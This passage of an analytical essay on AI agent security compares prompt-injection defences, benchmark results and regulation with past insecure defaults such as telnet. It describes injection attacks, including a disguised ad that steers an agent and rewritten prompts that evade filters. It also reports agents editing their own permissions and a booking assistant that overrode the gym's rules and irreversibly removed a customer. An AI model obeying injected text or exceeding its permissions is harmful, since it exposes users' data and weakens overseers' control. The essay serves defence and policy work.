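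It was also open to attacks that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The attack added no step to the plan, which already contained a click. This supports Piet and colleagues' case for named operations. A function that closes a cookie notice can do only that, whereas a click can do anything the page's designer wants.

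The zero for WebArena in the last row of the table doesn't apply to agents in general. Some requests in AgentDojo let outside text determine what the agent does, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address. When GPT-4o-mini had no defence, Ma and colleagues' fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests. The tasks that most need protection are therefore those an agent can't fully plan in advance.

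### Few signs of adoption

Wang and colleagues found eight research papers on trust labels, the category that includes CaMeL, and five on automated checks of whether an action fits the user's request. As of April 2026, they found neither in the published material on the 21 products they studied. Approvals, access limits and written rules each appeared in the material for at least 14 of them.

The count of zero for automated checks is now out of date, or nearly so, because Claude Code has an auto mode and Codex has automatic review. There is less evidence that products use trust labels or separate models. Archestra describes the two-model design in connection with its own platform, but its description doesn't show how many customers use it.

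Wang and colleagues recorded what vendors do but not why, so any explanation is partly inference. They interpret the pattern as a sign that companies have learned from experience to rely on people. That may be part of the reason, but approval prompts are also much easier to add to an existing loop than a planner and a new interpreter.

The loss of flexibility is a convincing reason not to use CaMeL in a general-purpose agent. Few vendors would accept a 13-point drop in completed tasks, and debugging is especially hard to plan in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) shows how to apply restricted designs to ten kinds of application, including software engineering agents, but agents built this way are intentionally unable to solve arbitrary tasks. That restriction is reasonable for an agent that only processes refunds, but it doesn't suit an assistant sold as able to do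 anything.

But some defences reduce usefulness much less. Progent, which limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, lowered it by at most 7 points in Ma and colleagues' tests. On GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of the rewritten attacks from 52.4% to 7.7%. Wang and colleagues cite another defence, RTBAS, which asks the user only about risky actions. In its designers' experiments, it prevented every targeted attack with a 2% loss of usefulness. No product in the survey had adopted it, so lost flexibility can't fully explain why few products use safer designs.

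Missing interfaces are a major reason few web agents use safer designs, but they matter little for agents that use named tools for email, calendars or databases. Peters-Gill and colleagues still had to add a description of what each tool returns, because a planner has to write code for a result it hasn't seen. They considered this a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

A more general obstacle is the work that safer designs require of users. CaMeL's designers acknowledged that users would have to write and maintain its security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he struggles to think through such policies himself. Models can't yet write them reliably, since one system that Wang and colleagues cite missed nearly 30% of the necessary rules.

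Vendors could do much of this work for their users. A shop's own agent could come with a policy of delivering only to saved addresses, and most customers would never need to know about it. This is harder for a general agent whose users connect MCP servers that the vendor has never seen.

### Better-trained models as a substitute

Vendors can also train models to ignore malicious instructions. Users don't have to configure anything, websites don't need new interfaces, and the agent keeps its open loop. Peters-Gill and colleagues' results, from 949 attack cases per model, show why this is attractive:

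| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL makes a very large difference for GPT-4.1. For the two strongest models, it prevents at most 1.5% of these attacks, and a vendor would have to accept noticeably fewer completed tasks in return. The low figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite probably has another cause. That model completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted.

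A low score on fixed attacks doesn't guarantee safety against new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score of zero as immunity, and cite a large test with adaptive attacks in which every leading model failed at least occasionally. Some of Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Both the models and the tests differed, but the contrast shows how much results can depend on the attacks and the harness.

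Claude Fable 5's figures are uncertain for a different reason. The model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when nobody attacked it, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Its success rate against attackers and its usefulness could both differ in a real product.

An attack that rarely succeeds can still have many victims. If 10,000 people's agents read the same malicious review and 1.5% obey it, the attacker gets 150 victims. Willison makes this argument about any defence that works 99% of the time, since an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 1%. A fixed program with no model calls would not obey the review, however well the attacker wrote it.

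Better training probably explains much of the continuing lack of interest in structural defences, because it has made the problem look small on the tests vendors can easily run. Better training can't explain the lack of interest in 2023, when models were much easier to fool, but CaMeL didn't exist then.

Vendors can use different designs for different tasks. Piet and colleagues still prefer ReAct for sites that change often, open-ended exploration, and tasks that span many sites. They suggest an agent could start with a fixed program and switch to the ReAct loop, with reduced privileges, only if the program fails and the user agrees. In the headphones example, the agent could then browse the shop freely if its first search found nothing, but it would have to ask before buying anything.

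## What the history of insecure defaults predicts for agents

Safer agent designs exist for some tasks, but vendors mostly don't use them. Administrators were in a similar position with telnet in 1995, and so were many web programmers with SQL in 2004. The table compares the dates in those cases with those for agents so far. "Open" means nobody knows yet.

| Default | Danger public | Usable replacement | Default changed | What remains |
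|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telnet | February 1994 | July 1995 | Piecemeal; Sun's Solaris included SSH from 2002 | Almost 800,000 addresses in January 2026 |
| Joined SQL queries | December 1998 | 1997 for Java, June 2004 for MySQL | Piecemeal; web frameworks from 2004, PHP's old functions removed in December 2015 | Uncommon in tested applications, but still second on MITRE's 2025 list |
| Shared device passwords | September 2016 | Before the warning | By law, from January 2020 in California and April 2024 in the UK | An unknown number of old devices |
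| The agent loop | September 2022 | 2023 to 2025 for tasks that an agent can plan in advance; open for other tasks | Not yet | Open |
| Broad agent permissions | April 2023 | Before the warning | In some products, such as LangChain's code-running agents in June 2024 | Open |

Prompt injection got its name four years and three months ago. The equivalent point for Telnet was May 1998, before OpenSSH existed. For SQL injection, it was March 2003, when MySQL still had no prepared statements. For shared passwords, it was December 2020, when California's law was in force but the UK's was more than three years away. Given this history, it isn't surprising that the standard loop is still in use.

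We can't use these lags to estimate how long an insecure default usually lasts, because people remember telnet, SQL injection and default passwords for having lasted so long. Suppose vendors ship 100 insecure defaults, correct 90 of them after one year and leave the other ten for 15 years. Someone who studies only the ten famous cases will find an average of 15 years, but the average for all 100 is 2.4 years. Microsoft took a year to turn on the Windows firewall by default after the Blaster worm, and many faster corrections probably left no written record.

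The old cases are more useful for showing what slows or speeds up a change in defaults. They suggest six predictions about agents. It is easy to make a prediction fit the cases it came from, so these six should be judged by what happens to agents over the next few years.

### Warnings alone will change little

In 1994, CERT told administrators to stop sending unencrypted passwords, but many servers that use telnet, which sends passwords that way, are still online. Microsoft asked people to turn on the Windows firewall and eventually had to turn it on by default.

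Warnings about agents have had similar results so far. *The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem* points out that MCP's June 2025 security advice discussed at length how a login can go wrong when an outside server sends an authorisation code back to the user's machine. A year later, a public advisory described a flaw in that step in Cherry Studio, a desktop AI assistant. The flaw was only of medium severity, but Cherry Studio's developers could have read about the danger beforehand.

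On 1 May 2026, government cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US also released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026; announced in CISA, 2026). They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. This advice does not appear to have slowed the move towards less supervision; Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code that August.

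The prediction would be wrong if several large vendors tightened their defaults within a year of a published warning, with no incident, law or easier alternative to explain the change. MongoDB is a partial exception among the older cases because it made its Linux packages safer well before the ransom attacks.

### Settings will change years before the architecture

PHP's developers switched off `register_globals` in under four years, but PHP still accepts SQL queries built by joining strings. Similarly, LangChain made its code-running agents opt-in after 14 months but still uses the open loop.

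Changing a setting is attractive because it can reduce the damage from a flaw without a redesign. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could forge a user's click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity with the default setting and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the assistant then read the data silently.

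If a leading general-purpose agent adopts a plan-first design by default before the end of 2028, that will be strong evidence against this prediction. MCP's new session system shows that structural changes can happen quickly, but that one had immediate benefits, whereas plan-first agents currently complete fewer tasks.

### New products will change before existing ones

Amazon's 2023 block on public access applied only to new S3 buckets, and the laws on connected devices don't change the password on a camera already in someone's home. Similarly, the design rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027, and to older products only if somebody substantially modifies them.

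LangChain likewise lets developers keep their old agents, and Anthropic left existing users' chosen permission modes alone when it made auto mode the default.

This prediction could easily fail for agents that run on a vendor's own servers. The vendor can impose a stricter setting on every customer at once, including those who chose the looser one. If vendors start doing that regularly, old and new customers will have the same protection. The prediction is more likely to hold for open-source agents and for programs that companies have built on a framework.

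### Safe designs will spread when they are easier to use

This prediction has the most support of the six, because it helps explain why some replacements spread faster than others. SSH gave users the same command line as telnet with less setup, and administrators adopted it without being legally required to. Database libraries such as Django's saved programmers typing. Unique device passwords cost manufacturers money and gave them little in return, so legislators had to require them.

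Sandboxes have a similar advantage for agents, because they reduce the number of approval prompts. The Frontier Model Forum describes another protection that requires no effort from the user. Some developers stop an agent from automatically opening any web address that isn't already publicly indexed. An attacker who wants the agent to send stolen data in a web address needs a new address for each theft. That address won't be indexed, so the check blocks the request, while ordinary browsing is mostly unaffected.

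Agents that use CaMeL, by contrast, still complete fewer tasks than agents without it, and someone has to write their policies, so CaMeL will probably spread first in products with one narrow job. This prediction would be wrong if many vendors voluntarily adopted CaMeL for general-purpose agents while it still had these drawbacks.

### Defaults will tighten after visible harm or a legal duty

*The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem* predicts that agents will have their "Code Red moment" before they have a security culture. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. The equivalent for agents might be a malicious prompt that spreads through shared MCP servers, or a mass theft of credentials through one popular connector. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a self-spreading prompt in 2023, using an email that forwarded itself.

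The older cases support the general order of events, but they don't show that a worm is necessary. Amazon acted after a series of leaks, and British manufacturers acted because a law required them to.

The response to OpenAI's test escapes in July 2026 also fits this pattern. Within three months, three US agencies had published advice on containing agents during training and testing, but it was mainly for laboratories and changed no product's default settings.

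Vendors may make a default more convenient even if it has caused no visible harm. Anthropic replaced Claude Code's approval prompts because they constantly interrupted people. Vendors can also choose a strict default at the start, as OpenAI did when it shipped Codex with network access off. If most vendors now restrict their agents further without a serious incident or a new legal duty, harm and liability matter less than the older cases suggest.

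### Abandoned installations will stay exposed for years

Agents are too new to provide much evidence for this prediction, and nobody has published a count of abandoned agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an invented example of how neglect could become dangerous. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its email, contracts and finances, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. Much later, an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's authority.

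An abandoned agent may do less harm than an abandoned router. A router keeps running as long as it has electricity, but most agents depend on a model that another company hosts, and they stop working when the owner stops paying or the company retires the model. The longer-lasting risks are probably old MCP servers, login tokens that nobody cancelled, and agents that run a downloaded model on the owner's computer.

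Repeated internet scans could test this prediction, as they did for telnet. It would be wrong if the number of exposed, outdated MCP servers fell by 90% within two years of a safer release.

### Why agents could change faster

A few companies control the leading models and many of the most popular agents, whereas in the telnet case thousands of administrators and device makers each had to act. Anthropic or OpenAI can change the default for millions of people in one release and undo the change the next day if it causes problems, which should make them more willing to try it.

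Better models can also reduce the danger without a change to the default. The agent loop becomes safer when its model gets better at ignoring malicious instructions, whereas telnet kept sending passwords in readable form no matter how long people used it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the strongest models resisted nearly every attack even without CaMeL. The loop could therefore last for decades, as the history suggests, and still do much less damage than telnet or SQL queries built by joining strings did.

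AI also makes old code easier to repair. A programmer checking 500 database queries will get bored and miss some, but a coding agent can go through all of them in one evening. *The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem* reports that an Anthropic researcher used a coding agent and a ten-line script to find a 23-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel and 22 recorded vulnerabilities in Firefox.

However, somebody still has to install the fix after a flaw is found. Mathspace, for example, was breached through Metabase after a fix was available. AI can't repair a forgotten router if its manufacturer no longer supplies updates. Software whose owners already maintain it will benefit most.

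### Why agents could change more slowly

Attackers have the same tools. Ma and colleagues automatically rewrote prompt injections that a filter had stopped, and the new versions often got past it. Constantin counted four research teams that each broke agents in a different way within about ten days in July 2026. Attackers who used sniffers and SQL injection in the 1990s had to do much more of this work themselves.

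An agent can also undo its own protection. A router doesn't turn telnet back on to help it finish a task, but an agent with a shell may be able to edit the file that holds its permissions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A vendor's correct default is therefore not enough if the agent can change it, and the settings need to be stored where the agent can't edit them.

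This can happen without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant asked to book gym classes in Australia. It altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal.

The biggest difference from earlier insecure defaults is that nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. Plan-first designs don't suit open-ended tasks, so for those tasks vendors are still waiting for a secure replacement, as SSH was for Telnet. The delay between getting a usable replacement and making it the default hasn't started for them.

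These differences make it likely that permissions will change faster than the older defaults did, because vendors already know how to restrict them and can update their products quickly. The differences give less reason to expect the open loop to end quickly.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers agents

The strongest legal pressure on agent defaults comes from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Annex I requires covered products to reach the market with a "secure by default configuration", unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. This and the Act's other design rules apply from December 2027, but manufacturers must already report actively exploited vulnerabilities, including those in products that were on sale before the reporting duty began.

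Whether the Act covers an agent depends largely on where the agent runs. The European Commission approved guidance on this on 27 July 2026, which isn't binding but which regulators are likely to follow. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance covers programs and browser extensions that people install, but generally not software they only access remotely. Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex should therefore be covered. An agent that people use only through a website may not be, even if it can do the same things. Separate EU rules apply to larger cloud providers.

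The model usually runs on a company's servers, even when the agent runs on the user's laptop. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer is responsible for its design, so Anthropic's hosted models would probably count as part of Claude Code. A small company that builds an agent on another company's model might be responsible for the agent but not for the model.

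Free frameworks have lighter duties or none. The European Commission's March draft of its July guidance, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), doesn't count sharing free and open-source code in a public repository as placing it on the market. The full duties can apply if a company charges for the software or uses it to make money from other services, so LangChain's duties depend on its business model. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have fewer duties, and the Act may apply to MCP in this way. A company that builds MCP or LangChain into a commercial product has to check those components itself, and may then press their maintainers for safer defaults.

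The Act doesn't list which agent settings count as secure. Technical standards are supposed to supply those details, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reported that the EU had not yet formally recognised any standard for this purpose. The last standards are due by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

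Annex I could also affect the agent loop. It requires manufacturers to protect commands and configuration from manipulation the user hasn't authorised, and to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators probably won't read the second requirement so strictly that it bans any agent a web page can hijack, because the requirements depend on an assessment of each product's risks. But *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the guidance by the law firm Orrick, notes that a manufacturer may have to change a product's design or purpose if no available measure deals with a risk adequately. The manufacturer of an agent might then have to switch to a plan-first design or stop offering the agent for sensitive work.

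Older agents may come under the Act sooner than older cameras because they are updated more often. An update can count as a substantial modification if it introduces risks that the manufacturer's original assessment didn't foresee. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of new interfaces that outsiders can reach, so a release that connects a coding agent to the web might qualify. Even then, according to Orrick, the maker of a pre-deadline product wouldn't have to bring all of it up to the new standard.

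### Standards, audits and buyers

American work on agent security is still voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). On 27 October it published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, part of a series on how agents prove their identity and receive permissions. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with a new index of attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. Shared terms should help buyers compare products, but they don't require vendors to change any settings.

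In their joint key practices, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and permitting only listed destinations where possible. This advice is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the practices the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes for model tests. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but say the practices may also suit companies that deploy them.

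These practices deal with agents that exceed their instructions, which is a different problem from prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the harmful action. If an agent sends out a password file primarily because of a hidden instruction on a web page, that is not a control incident. A company could therefore report no control incidents while attackers regularly hijacked its product, so buyers would need separate figures for the two problems.

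Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also accepted outside audits. They signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 30 September 2026). (US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI.) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring external auditors, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

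An auditor could examine an agent's default permissions and how many people turn the protections off. It is too early to know whether auditors will do this or concentrate on the models. The accord also doesn't include Cursor, LangChain or open-source projects such as OpenClaw, and it has no penalties like those in the UK's password law.

Large customers could have more influence, because they can make a safer default profitable. A bank with 10,000 programmers, for example, could refuse to buy a coding agent unless network access is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on. The Cyber Resilience Act lets any organisation demand stricter security than the legal minimum when it buys a product, and requires EU governments to consider the Act's requirements in their own purchasing. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's agent initiative may eventually influence purchasing rules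 in the United States.

Insurers could reinforce this by charging more to cover a company whose agents run without a sandbox. To set a fair price, they would need to know how often different setups lead to losses, but companies have used agents widely for only a short time. Without that information, an insurer might exclude agents from a policy. That would make some companies more cautious about using agents, but it would give vendors no reason to prefer one default over another.
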